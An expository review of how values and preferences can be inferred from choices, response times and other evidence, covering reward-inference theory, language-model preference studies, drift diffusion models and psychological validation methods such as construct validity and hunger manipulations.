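Extra environments help if the observer knows how the person turns values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without this knowledge, no amount of behaviour is enough to infer the person's values.

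The argument models a person as two parts. The *reward function* assigns a value to each action in each situation, and the *planner* turns a reward function into behaviour. All of the person's rationality, habits and biases belong to the planner. Observers see only the behaviour, so any pair of planner and reward function that produces it is a candidate explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation could add nothing.

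If any procedure may count as a planner, every reward function fits. Pick whatever rewards you like, and pair them with a planner that ignores its input and always gives out the observed behaviour. This is the whole proof of their first theorem, and they call it trivial. A student who always takes chocolate over raisins shows what it means:

- She values chocolate more, and takes what she values most.
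- She values raisins more, and takes what she values least.
- She values them equally, and takes chocolate out of habit.

All three lines predict the same choice tomorrow and every day after. But someone who wanted to give her the better snack should give her chocolate according to the first line, raisins according to the second, and either one according to the third.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that we cannot rule out the second and third lines by preferring the simplest explanation, even if those lines seem far-fetched. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Adding one short instruction to that program, to apply the planner to the rewards, makes it produce the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

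Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum. One starts from a description of everything the student does, then adds that each thing she does is worth 1 to her, that everything else is worth 0, and that she takes whatever is worth most. The additions are short and make her perfectly rational by definition. Two other explanations are just as short. One gives her no values and a planner that is pure habit, and the other reverses both the values and the planner, so that she always pursues what she likes least. The reversal works on any explanation, including the correct one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's real values from their exact opposite.

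A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it has to describe what the student does and also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Psychologists have found, for example, that irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of the student's true values would need to quantify such effects for her.

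Some steps of the argument are more secure than others. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits the behaviour. The claim about short, absurd explanations depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, citing the complexity of human biases, disagreement about what counts as rational, and the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the correct one.

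Examining the program that generates a behaviour could help identify the values behind it. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his behaviour, that his cards are better. The two motives assign exactly opposite values to winning that hand. Her call fits both, but the steps of her reasoning would distinguish them, since one version of Alice relies on the cards and the other on Bob's manner. An observer would still have to know what each step refers to.

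### Modest assumptions, and where they come from

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must be relying on shared assumptions as well as on behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Despite their result, they hope that a few minimal assumptions will let an observer infer the rest from data.

If we assume that the student is more likely to take a snack the more she values it, we can rule out all but the first of the three lines. Every estimator discussed so far relies on this assumption, and few people would dispute it for chocolate and raisins. But it doesn't determine the distances between values, as Cavagnaro and Regenwetter's gamblers showed, or whether attractive packaging makes the student choose a snack that she doesn't value more. The theorem therefore casts less doubt on the order of her preferences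 than on the finer conclusions that researchers want to draw.

Schwarzer and colleagues instead learn from examples how behaviour relates to rewards. They collect behaviour from tasks with known rewards and train a neural network to predict the rewards from the behaviour. This requires no theory of how people choose, but the behaviour in training must be of the same kind as the behaviour in use. They prove that, under this condition and some technical ones, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate the behaviour allows, given enough data.

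They tested this with a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 100 demonstrations each. In some tests, the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place, which in the most extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. The network could handle this because the training examples revealed the rule. In another test, the task was to pick up an object and move it, but the demonstrator only gestured towards the destination. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrator made no progress. The approach worked less well when the robot later explored situations missing from the training examples, because the network sometimes assigned high rewards to the wrong places in those situations.

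One could apply the same idea to a student by training an estimator on her choices between tokens of known worth and then using it on her choices between snacks. The weak point is the requirement that the behaviour be of the same kind, since nobody could verify that her mistakes with tokens resemble her mistakes with snacks.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether language models share people's assumptions about what matters. They invented users whose choices always had two possible explanations. For example, a user might always choose an AI assistant that avoided harm and used formal language over one that was fair and used informal language. After seeing 5, 20 or 40 such choices, a language model had to predict whether the user would prefer an informal assistant that avoided harm or a formal one that was fair. Its prediction would show whether it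 had attributed the earlier choices to the moral value or to the style.

On average, nine models followed the moral value in only 30 per cent of predictions, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to generalise from the deeper value raised the rate, but it stayed below chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues count the moral value as the right answer, and human raters reliably distinguished such values from matters of style. But the users' choices support both answers equally, so the models lacked, or did not apply, an assumption that the researchers considered obvious, rather than misreading the evidence.

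### Language models with installed preferences

A language model, like a simulated chooser, can have known values, but it can also give its own account of them, which a simulated chooser usually cannot. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to choose according to preferences picked at random.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. For every character, the researchers drew five weights between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 of each character's choices, without including the weights in the training examples.

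Next, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and Plunkett and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, without seeing any of the choices, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each feature. The researchers then trained the models to report the installed weights for half the characters, tested them on the other half, and swapped the halves and repeated this. Finally, they examined 100 new characters with no installed preferences.

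| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights with installed weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports with fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports with fitted weights, new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, had almost no correlation with the fitted weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models were not just guessing what most people would want in a condo.

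Unlike the snack experiments, this design provides a third set of numbers to compare with both the estimates and the reports. Some ambiguity remains, because the installed weights are the true weights behind the training examples but not necessarily the model's own. A correlation of 0.84 may mean that GPT-4o learned the weights imperfectly, or that 50 choices were too few for the regression to recover five weights accurately. Parameter recovery could help distinguish these explanations. If a simple program made the same 50 choices per character by applying the installed weights exactly, and the regression recovered its weights with a correlation of only 0.84, estimation error alone could account for the whole shortfall.

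Any such error also makes the reports look less accurate than they are, because Plunkett and colleagues score them against the fitted weights. If the fitted weights had a reliability of 0.8, Spearman's correction would raise the correlation from 0.54 to about 0.60.

The improvement after training has more than one possible explanation. It extended to characters not in the training examples and to preferences that nobody had installed, which suggests that the models did not simply memorise answers. They may partly have learned how to use the scale, for example by giving more negative weights. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning to choose by certain weights may also have created a tendency to state those weights without inspecting the decision process, and they do not claim that the models introspect.

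Nobody had set the weights for the new characters, so the reports could only be checked against another estimate, as in a study of snack choices. The correlations were similar before and after training, which makes it plausible that the installed preferences are a fair guide to the models' other preferences of this kind. However, all of these preferences concerned options described by five numbers.

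These results are even harder to extend to people. The training examples followed a weighted sum, as the regression assumes, so conditions for the estimator were nearly ideal. Most of the people whom Morris and colleagues studied were better described by a shortcut than by a weighted sum. The installed weights also stayed the same, whereas a student's liking for salty snacks can change within an hour. And a model that learns a preference from 50 consistent examples may learn to make the choice and to describe it at the same time, which is not how people acquire preferences.

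Researchers could make the artificial chooser more lifelike by training a model to decide by a single feature, or to change how much weight it gives each feature halfway through a session. They could then see whether the regression and the reports go wrong separately or together. This would show which faults can be detected by comparing estimates with reports, but not how common those faults are in people.

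## What can be checked using the choices themselves?

Even without known values, a researcher can compare the student's choices with one another, with her choices on another day, and with how long she took to make each one.

### Do the choices fit together?

If the student usually takes chocolate over pretzels and pretzels over raisins, she should usually take chocolate over raisins. Economists call this property transitivity. If she usually takes raisins over chocolate instead, her choices form a cycle that no fixed set of values can explain, assuming she is more likely to take whichever snack is worth more to her.

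This test applies to one person at a time. Suppose three students rank the snacks differently. One puts chocolate first, then pretzels, then raisins. Another puts pretzels first, then raisins, then chocolate, and the last puts raisins first, then chocolate, then pretzels. As a group, they prefer chocolate to pretzels, pretzels to raisins, and raisins to chocolate, each by two votes to one, even though each student is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* cites it as an obstacle to finding a group's preferences from pairwise choices. A cycle in pooled data is therefore no evidence that individuals lack stable values.

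To fit the drift diffusion model, choices must be more than transitive. Their log-odds must satisfy the triangle equality, and the threshold calculated from a pair's choice share and mean decision time must be the same for every pair. Baldassi and colleagues showed how to test whether choices and decision times fit the model, and Berlinghieri and colleagues refer researchers to that test because their own estimator assumes the model.

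The test can detect the earlier problem of the chocolate bar with one extra square, which is easy to compare with the ordinary bar but not with crisps. Suppose the student takes the larger bar over the ordinary one in 95 per cent of trials (odds of 19 to 1), and the ordinary bar over crisps in 60 per cent (1.5 to 1). Under the model, the odds of taking the larger bar over crisps should be the product of these, 28.5 to 1, or 97 per cent. If she takes it only 62 per cent of the time, the model is wrong, because the two bars are far apart when compared directly but almost equal when each is compared with crisps.

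Response times can refute the model even when the choices fit it. In the earlier worked example, each of the three pairs implied a squared threshold of about 4. If the student had taken twice as long to choose between A and C, that pair would have implied about 8, while the other two still implied about 4.

With few trials, however, the test will rarely detect a violation. In that example, choice shares of 70, 70 and 80 per cent left a discrepancy of 0.31 in the log-odds. With 20 trials per pair, the standard error of that discrepancy is about 0.89. The experimenter would need roughly 660 trials per pair for the discrepancy to reach twice its standard error, so an ordinary experiment may pass the test only because it has too little data.

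A test can also miss errors by treating choices and response times separately. In *Testing the Drift Diffusion Model*, Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020) criticise a rival test for ignoring the correlation between the two. If the student is always slower when she picks the less valuable snack, her choice shares and overall mean response times could still fit the basic model, even though the model rules out that pattern.

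A failed test shows that the model does not fit, but not why. The student may follow a rule of thumb, or her values may have changed over lunch. A pass is even less informative about whether the estimates measure worth. If bright packaging adds 1 to the apparent value of chocolate in every comparison, the differences in value still add up, and her choices and times will fit the model perfectly.

### Do people choose the same way again?

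Repeating the experiment shows how much the estimates depend on chance and on a person's mood that day. In a study in Zurich, 23 young adults completed the same food task five times over 14 days. They rated 180 foods for taste and healthiness in the first and last sessions, and 60 of those foods in the other three. In every session they made 210 choices between two foods, knowing that they would have to eat one of the foods they chose. They followed their own inclination for about half of the choices, and the experimenters asked them to consider healthiness for the rest.

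The researchers measured stability with an intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if every session gave the same result.

| Measure | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| How often a person took the healthier food, choosing freely | 0.81 |
| The same, when asked to consider healthiness | 0.81 |
| Healthiness ratings of 60 foods | 0.81 |
| Taste ratings of 60 foods | 0.58 |

Choices therefore seem more stable than taste ratings, but the two sets of figures measure stability differently. The figures for choices use one number per person, the share of healthier choices in about 100 trials. That share could stay almost the same even if many individual choices changed between sessions. The figures for ratings treat each food separately, and participants rated each food for taste only once per session. The pairs of foods also differed between sessions, so the study doesn't show how often people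 would repeat a particular choice.

Estimated values can be less stable than the choices they are inferred from. The researchers fitted a version of the drift diffusion model that estimates how much weight a person gives to taste and to healthiness, and which of the two they consider first. When people chose freely, these estimates had only fair to poor reliability. Healthiness hardly influenced those choices, so the model had little information about when people began to consider it. When the experimenters drew attention to healthiness, reliability was good to excellent. A researcher should therefore check the stability of both the estimates and the choices.

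In the same study, taste ratings from the first session correctly predicted 72 per cent of free choices in that session and were not significantly worse at predicting choices in later sessions. This is some evidence that people's tastes did not drift steadily, since drift should have made the old ratings less accurate. Values may instead fluctuate within a session, as they seemed to in the snack study, and then return to roughly the same level. With only 23 people, though, the researchers could have missed a moderate decline in accuracy.

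Repeating the choices cannot expose a bias that is present every time. People were just as consistent when the experimenters asked them to consider healthiness as when they chose freely, but they chose differently, and their taste ratings predicted only 57 per cent of the choices they made when asked to consider healthiness. An estimator would return two stable sets of values for the same foods, and retesting can't show which set, if either, reflects what the foods are worth to the person.

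It can, however, show how well any model could predict someone's choices. *Measuring the completeness of race models for perceptual decision making* (2023) applies this idea to judgements about moving dots. Participants saw identical displays a week apart, and the consistency of their answers gave an estimate of how well the best possible model could perform. Suppose the student takes chocolate over pretzels in 75 per cent of trials, independently each time. Any two of her choices will agree only 62.5 per cent of the time, and nobody who knows only which pair she faces can predict more than 75 per cent of her choices correctly in the long run. A model that predicts 72 per cent correctly is therefore close to the limit for that pair, although it would seem mediocre if 100 per cent were thought possible.

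### Can the estimates predict choices they were not fitted to?

An estimator with many adjustable parameters can match the choices it was fitted to by fitting their noise. Researchers therefore set some choices aside and test whether the estimates predict them. How much a successful prediction shows depends on which choices they set aside. A researcher can predict further trials with the same pair of options from how often the student chose each one before, without estimating any values. Predicting choices between a pair the student has never faced also tests whether values inferred from other pairs combine correctly. Predicting choices in a different task or by a different person is a still more demanding test.

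Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, compared the drift diffusion model with logistic regression in two experiments. The drift diffusion model predicted new choices more accurately in both, and also predicted how long those choices would take. *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* reports a similar advantage over a standard choice model in experiments with consumers. The advantage extended to new people and new choice environments, and was larger for new people than for further choices by the same people.

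*Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, makes a more recent comparison using choices between lotteries. People chose repeatedly between each lottery and the same reference lottery. The researchers ranked the lotteries from those choices alone, then predicted choices in pairs that did not include the reference.

Their method uses response times to rank two lotteries when a person prefers both to the reference. For each lottery, it finds the time by which the person had chosen it in half of all its trials against the reference. Suppose the student chooses chocolate over raisins 80 per cent of the time, and pretzels over raisins just as often. If she has chosen chocolate in half of its trials within 1.2 seconds, but takes 1.9 seconds to reach half for pretzels, the method ranks chocolate higher. This requires symmetrical noise and the same link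 between speed and value for both pairs. If pretzels came in an unfamiliar packet that took longer to recognise, the method would tend to rank them too low.

The researchers compared this method with four standard ones, each of which assumes a formula for people's attitude to risk and a particular kind of noise. The new method predicted 76 per cent of choices correctly in a dataset of 60 people, while none of the standard methods exceeded 60 per cent. In a smaller dataset, the new method predicted 72 per cent correctly and the standard methods at most 59 per cent.

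These results don't show how much of the improvement came from response times. The standard methods describe each person's tastes with a fixed formula, whereas the new one can put the lotteries in any order, so the extra flexibility may have helped too. A fairer comparison would be with a method that ranks lotteries by how often each person chose them over the reference, which is just as flexible but doesn't use response times.

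The advantage also disappeared when the researchers predicted the share of times a person would choose each lottery, which required assuming that the noise has the same shape for every pair. The response-time method's average error was 21 percentage points in the larger dataset and 26 in the smaller one, compared with 14 and 19 for the best standard method, which was different in each dataset. Earlier results for Clithero's snack data were similar. The response-time method correctly predicted 81 per cent of choices, but its average error for choice shares was 24 points, compared with 21 for Clithero's drift diffusion model.

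### A bias that improves prediction

Good predictions cannot show that the estimates measure what the options are worth. For example, suppose a student is choosing between three brands of chocolate. The familiar brand is worth 1 to her, a better one 2 and a plain one 0. But whenever she sees the familiar wrapper, she chooses as though that brand were worth 2 more than it is. The table shows her choices under the logit rule.

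| Choice | Share implied by true worth | Share she actually chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar over better | 27% | 73% |
| Familiar over plain | 73% | 95% |
| Better over plain | 88% | 88% |

A researcher who fits only the first two pairs will estimate the familiar brand at 3, the better one at 2 and the plain one at 0. These values exactly predict the student's choices in the third pair, which the researcher left out of the fitting. They also pass the consistency test and will remain stable as long as the habit lasts. The true values would predict her choices worse, so a researcher who kept whichever values predicted best would reject the correct ones.

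A different task might reveal the problem. If the student tasted the chocolates without their wrappers, she would choose the familiar brand over the better one only 27 per cent of the time, not the 73 per cent the researcher predicted. This would show that the estimate depended on the wrapper, but not which task measures her values, because some people do care about the brand.

### Can response times replace an assumption about noise?

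Response times can sometimes take the place of the assumption about noise that choices alone require, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove.

Suppose the student chooses between chocolate and raisins 100 times, and we count her choices from fastest to slowest. If, at every cut-off time, she has chosen chocolate at least as many times as raisins up to that point, chocolate must be worth at least as much to her on average. In this table, she chooses chocolate 60 times in both cases, but only the steady-appetite case meets this condition.

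| Response time | Steady appetite: chocolate / raisins | Swinging appetite: chocolate / raisins |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 second | 15 / 8 | 5 / 30 |
| Up to 2 seconds | 45 / 25 | 40 / 39 |
| Any | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

If her appetite swings, as in the earlier example, her fastest choices are mostly of raisins, so it may be wrong to rank chocolate above raisins just because she chose it more often.

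The result depends on several conditions:

- On each occasion, she takes whichever snack is worth more to her at that moment.
- These momentary differences average out to the true difference in value.
- Larger momentary differences produce faster choices, and the relationship is the same whichever snack she takes.
- She faces the pair often enough for the researcher to estimate how her response times are distributed for each choice.

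The researcher doesn't need to know how much a larger difference in value speeds up a choice, or whether the noise is symmetrical. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that skewed noise can arise naturally. In their example, someone whose attitude to risk varies from moment to moment chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time, although the gamble has slightly higher average utility.

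The test can support the majority choice or leave the question open, but it can never favour the minority choice. The last cut-off includes all the choices, so the snack chosen less often must be behind at that point. For the student with the swinging appetite, the test therefore keeps us from concluding too hastily that she prefers chocolate, but it doesn't establish that she prefers raisins.

It also works as a consistency test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the snack she chooses more often will always pass if the noise is symmetrical and larger differences produce faster choices. It will also always pass under a drift diffusion model with a threshold that stays constant or falls over time. If that snack fails by more than sampling error can explain, all of these models are wrong for that pair.

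### Habits that response times confirm

Response times can expose some biases, depending on how the bias works. Suppose two brands are worth the same to the student, but out of habit she begins each decision already leaning towards the familiar one. In a drift diffusion model with a threshold of 2, this lean could lead her to choose the familiar brand 73 per cent of the time, taking about 1.2 seconds on average when she chose it and 2.5 seconds when she chose the other. If she chose it just as often because it was worth more to her, both choices would take about 1.8 seconds on average. A researcher could tell these cases apart by fitting a model with an adjustable starting point.

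The test that counts choices by speed would indicate a preference where there was none, because her quick choices of the familiar brand would put it ahead at every cut-off. This could happen even if the other brand were worth slightly more. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because her speed reflects the initial lean as well as the momentary difference in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the interpretation of response times.

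If familiarity instead raises the drift, as though the brand really were worth more, response times won't reveal the error, because they will match the inflated value just as the choices do.

Collecting more kinds of behaviour does not necessarily solve this. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), Jiang, Liu and colleagues asked 30 people to choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their method treats time spent looking at a feature as a sign of its importance. It also assumes that a person's choices, response times and looking times are unrelated once we know their preferences. If a prominent label attracts both people's eyes and their choices, the method will count one influence as two independent pieces of evidence.

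### When the target is itself an estimate

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, published in May 2026, examines whether response times can reveal a group's average preference when nobody knows who made which choice. Estimating this average from choices alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose 75 people value A at 1 more than B, 25 value B at 4 more than A, and each person's log-odds of choosing their preferred option equal that difference. A then wins about 55 per cent of the pooled choices, even though B is worth 0.25 more on average.

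The 25 people who prefer B will tend to choose quickly, and the paper's estimator uses this. It converts each choice into a score that depends on its response time, then averages the scores. If everyone follows a drift diffusion model with the same known threshold, the average is correct however preferences vary, even if each person makes only one choice. When the threshold is unknown, the estimator estimates it mainly from the fastest responses. Non-decision time distorts these responses most, so the estimator has to adjust for it.

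*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* first tests its estimator on simulated people whose average preference is known. As the data grew, the error of an estimator that used choices alone levelled off, while the error of the one that also used response times kept falling.

With real people, the target was the average of the logistic fits to each person's choices between money now and money later. The researchers tried to recover that average from anonymous samples of up to 5,000 choices drawn from the same data. They compared only the relative weights on money and delay, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when these match exactly. The estimator that used response times reached about 0.998, while the one that used only choices stayed at 0.993 to 0.994. The angle between the estimated and target weight vectors was about 4 degrees with response times and 6 or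 7 degrees without.

This agreement shows that response times can largely make up for not knowing who made each choice, which is useful when a company cannot fit a separate model to each person because its data are anonymous. The agreement is weaker evidence that either result describes what people value, because the target and the samples came from the same choices and so share the same biases and some of the same random error.

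A mismatch would be hard to interpret too. Logistic weights also reflect caution, so cautious people get more weight in the target. If they were more patient, the target would overstate the group's patience. An estimator that recovered the true average exactly would then score below 1.

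## What outside evidence can stand in for the missing truth?

A researcher who only compares a person's choices with one another cannot detect a bias that affects them all. Outside evidence may reveal it, even if no single piece establishes what the person truly values. Psychologists have long relied on such evidence when measuring anxiety and intelligence, which also cannot be observed directly.

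### Judging a measure by its relations to other things

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to test a measure when no available standard is good enough to check it against. The method, *construct validation*, starts from a theory of what the hidden attribute should and should not be related to. The researcher then checks whether the scores show that pattern.

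"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, and at 0.45 with how tense their friends think they are. The scores are almost unrelated to students' social class and career goals, so the test is unlikely to be measuring academic ambition instead.

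Cronbach and Meehl recognise the problem that Berlinghieri and colleagues encountered, and add that when two measures disagree, the researcher's idea of the attribute may be wrong rather than either measure. Several relations are more informative than a single correlation, because a wrong explanation would have to account for all of them.

A measure can even replace the standard that first supported it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they began to trust mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. The readings then turned out to be more consistent than touch. Different observers agreed on them, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the reading. We now trust the thermometer when it disagrees with our hands. A value estimator could replace people's ratings in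 the same way if its estimates followed regularities that the ratings did not.

Researchers can sometimes put rough limits on how much of a measure reflects the intended attribute. Suppose the values estimated from people's snack choices correlate at 0.40 with packaging brightness, which we assume is unrelated to a snack's worth. Then at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variance in the estimates is irrelevant. If the estimates also correlate at 0.60 with how much people enjoy eating the snacks, at least 36 per cent may reflect worth. The relevant share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent.

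These figures come from Cronbach and Meehl's example about creativity, and they call the lower limit tentative. The upper limit also depends on an assumption, since better chocolate may come in brighter packaging. Even so, a wide range is more useful than just saying that a measure is valid. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed the advice to quantify validity.

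### Two traits measured by two methods

Two measures can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Evidence is *convergent* when different methods agree about the same trait, and *discriminant* when measures of different traits don't agree too closely.

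One of their examples comes from a 1937 study of hunger and thirst in animals. The researcher measured both drives with an obstruction box, which tests how readily an animal crosses a barrier to reach a reward, and with an activity wheel, which records how much the animal runs. The table gives the correlations.

| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst, box | 0.54 | | |
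| Hunger, wheel | 0.48 | 0.31 | |
| Thirst, wheel | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The two measures of hunger correlate at 0.48, which looks encouraging by itself and is also higher than the correlations between hunger on one apparatus and thirst on the other (0.35 and 0.31). The two measures of thirst correlate at only 0.33, about the same as these mismatched pairs.

The wheel hardly distinguishes hunger from thirst. Its scores for the two drives correlate at 0.87, about as closely as each correlates with itself on a repeat test (0.83 and 0.92). The wheel may mostly measure how active an animal is. Campbell and Fiske found such strong effects of method throughout the research they reviewed.

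A researcher could build the same table for food choices, with concern for taste and concern for healthiness as the traits. One method could be to fit weights to people's choices, and the other to ask people to state their weights. Someone who chooses very consistently will get larger fitted weights for both traits, and someone who favours the top of the scale will state larger weights for both. A correlation of 0.5 between fitted and stated taste weights would therefore mean little if fitted taste weights also correlated at 0.5 with stated health weights.

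The table cannot reveal a bias that affects one trait under both methods. Suppose some participants want the experimenter to think they eat well. They will say that health matters to them and choose more salads while the experimenter is watching. The two measures of health will then agree with each other and differ from the measures of taste, just as they would if they were valid.

### Making people hungry

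Cronbach and Meehl also suggest deliberately changing the attribute and checking whether the measure changes with it. Nobody knows what nachos are worth to a student, but their value to her relative to cucumber should probably rise after a night without food.

In *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, March and Gluth (2024) tested 70 people twice, usually about a week apart, after an overnight fast each time. In one session participants drank a protein shake containing a quarter of their daily energy needs, and in the other they had nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, their hunger fell by an average of 36 points in the session with the shake and rose by an average of 22 in the other.

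In each session, participants rated 66 foods and then made 190 choices between pairs of them while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each food appeared as a photograph with its Nutri-Score, a grade from A to E for nutritional quality. Participants received one of the foods they had chosen.

The main analysis used trials in which one food was tastier and the other healthier, according to the person's own ratings. As March and Gluth had predicted, participants favoured the tastier food more when hungry (p = 0.04). Their model implies that a typical person with average looking times chose the tastier food about 67 per cent of the time when hungry and 63 per cent when sated. The effect was much stronger when March and Gluth compared high-calorie with low-calorie foods.

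A value estimator would pass this kind of test if its estimates for nachos rose relative to those for cucumber when people were hungry. The test checks the direction of the change but not its size, because nobody knows how much hunger should add. If the true value of nachos rises from 2 to 3, an estimator that squares values will show a rise from 4 to 9 and pass as easily as an accurate one. The test would also miss an equal rise in the value of every food, unless the experimenter offered choices between food and something else, such as money.

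The estimates should also not change where hunger is irrelevant. March, Ting and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, report two further tasks that the same 70 people completed: choosing between a smaller book voucher soon and a larger one later, and dividing money between themselves and a charity. Hunger did not make them significantly more impatient or more selfish.

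If hunger had simply made people impulsive, all three kinds of choice would probably have changed. The result is therefore useful discriminant evidence, but the researchers had expected hunger to affect all three, and an experiment with 70 people could have missed small effects.

Participants knew whether they were in the hungry or the sated session, and expectations can alter appetite. March and Gluth cite a study in which people wanted food less after drinking water that they expected to reduce their hunger. A reviewer of their paper also pointed out that the design cannot separate the effect of the nutrients from the effect of having a drink at all. This matters less for testing an estimator, because if a student wants nachos less because she believes she is full, their value to her has still fallen. The more serious risk is that participants chose what they thought the experimenters expected,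 since their choices would then have changed without any change in value.

### Did hunger change value or attention?

Hungry participants spent about one percentage point more of their looking time on the tastier food. When March and Gluth accounted for looking time, the estimated effect of hunger on choice fell from 0.27 to 0.19 (95 per cent interval −0.02 to 0.41). They conclude that attention mediated the effect of hunger.

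The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. About 70 per cent of the estimated effect remained, and the regression that gave p = 0.04 also accounted for looking time. People may also look longer at a food because they already want it. The experimenters varied hunger but not where people looked, so they cannot say how much looking influenced what people chose.

March and Gluth then fitted an extended drift diffusion model that uses the eye-tracking data. In simplified form, while a person looks at the photographs, the drift towards the tastier food is proportional to

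ω × taste advantage − φ × (1 − ω) × health disadvantage

Here ω is the weight on taste, and φ is the fraction of the health information that still counts while the person is not looking at it. (The full model also discounts whichever food the person is not looking at.) The plausible range for ω was 0.70 to 0.83 when people were sated and 0.79 to 0.92 when they were hungry. Hunger also reduced φ but had no clear effect on the threshold. According to the model, hunger made people care more about taste and neglect health information more when looking elsewhere.

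Without eye tracking, a rise in ω and a fall in φ are hard to tell apart. Suppose nachos are 3 points tastier than cucumber and 6 points less healthy. With ω at 0.76 and φ at 1, the formula gives 0.84. Raising ω to 0.86 increases this to 1.74. Keeping ω at 0.76 and lowering φ to 0.38 gives almost the same result, 1.73. Eye tracking helps because φ reduces the influence of health only while the person is looking at the photographs, whereas ω matters wherever she looks.

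*Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice* reports a test of its model on simulated data, as the rules for parameter recovery recommend. Its figures show correlations above 0.9 between true and recovered values for both ω and φ. The correlation was only about 0.7 for a matching parameter for neglected taste information, so the finding that hunger left that parameter unchanged is less secure.

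An estimator that used only choices and response times would attribute both changes to the value of nachos. That would be correct if hunger makes the student care less about health, because nachos are then worth more to her. But if she cares as much as before and overlooks the Nutri-Score, her choices overstate what nachos are worth to her. An experimenter could test the estimator by enlarging the Nutri-Score, which should change what people notice without changing what the food is worth to them. If the estimator measures worth, its estimates should stay the same.

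March and Gluth's model takes each person's taste and health ratings as inputs, so the study also doesn't directly test an estimator that works without reports. Participants gave new ratings in each session, so if nachos tasted better to hungry people, part of the change in value would appear in the ratings and not in ω.

### Can a brain signal measure value independently?

Brain scans seem to offer evidence of value that doesn't depend on people's choices or their answers to questions. Neuroscientists most often look for value in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* reviews earlier work showing that activity there tracks the subjective value of food, money, faces, paintings and charities, even when people are only looking at the items or doing an unrelated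 task. In the snack study by Zylberberg and colleagues, activity there tracked the updated values. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* reports that activity in the dorsomedial region rose with the value of the chosen option relative to the rejected one, in choices about both delay and risk.

If the brain signal appears without any choice or rating, habits of choosing and rating might not distort it. But researchers identified the signal by comparing brain activity with values taken from ratings or choices. If bright packaging inflates both ratings and choices, a signal selected for matching them may be inflated too. Its agreement with a new set of estimates would then be weak evidence that those estimates are accurate.

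A measure can succeed despite such a beginning, as the thermometer did, but Hayden and Niv think the difficulty is deeper for value. To show that some neurons encode value and not merely preference, a researcher would need cases where the two differ and would have to know the value in those cases, which is impossible without an external reference point. They call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". They also note that exposing people to an item or directing their attention to it can change their preferences, though it should not change the item's economic worth. Activity in the brain areas associated with value changes too, as though it followed the preference.

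Hayden and Niv also argue that the brain may learn what to do without calculating what each option is worth. Some machine learning programs work this way, strengthening actions that turn out better than expected and weakening the others. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such a program may learn to always take the third, ending with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then gets as much juice as possible, but the strengths do not show that the second action yields twice as much as the first, or that the fourth yields as much as the third.

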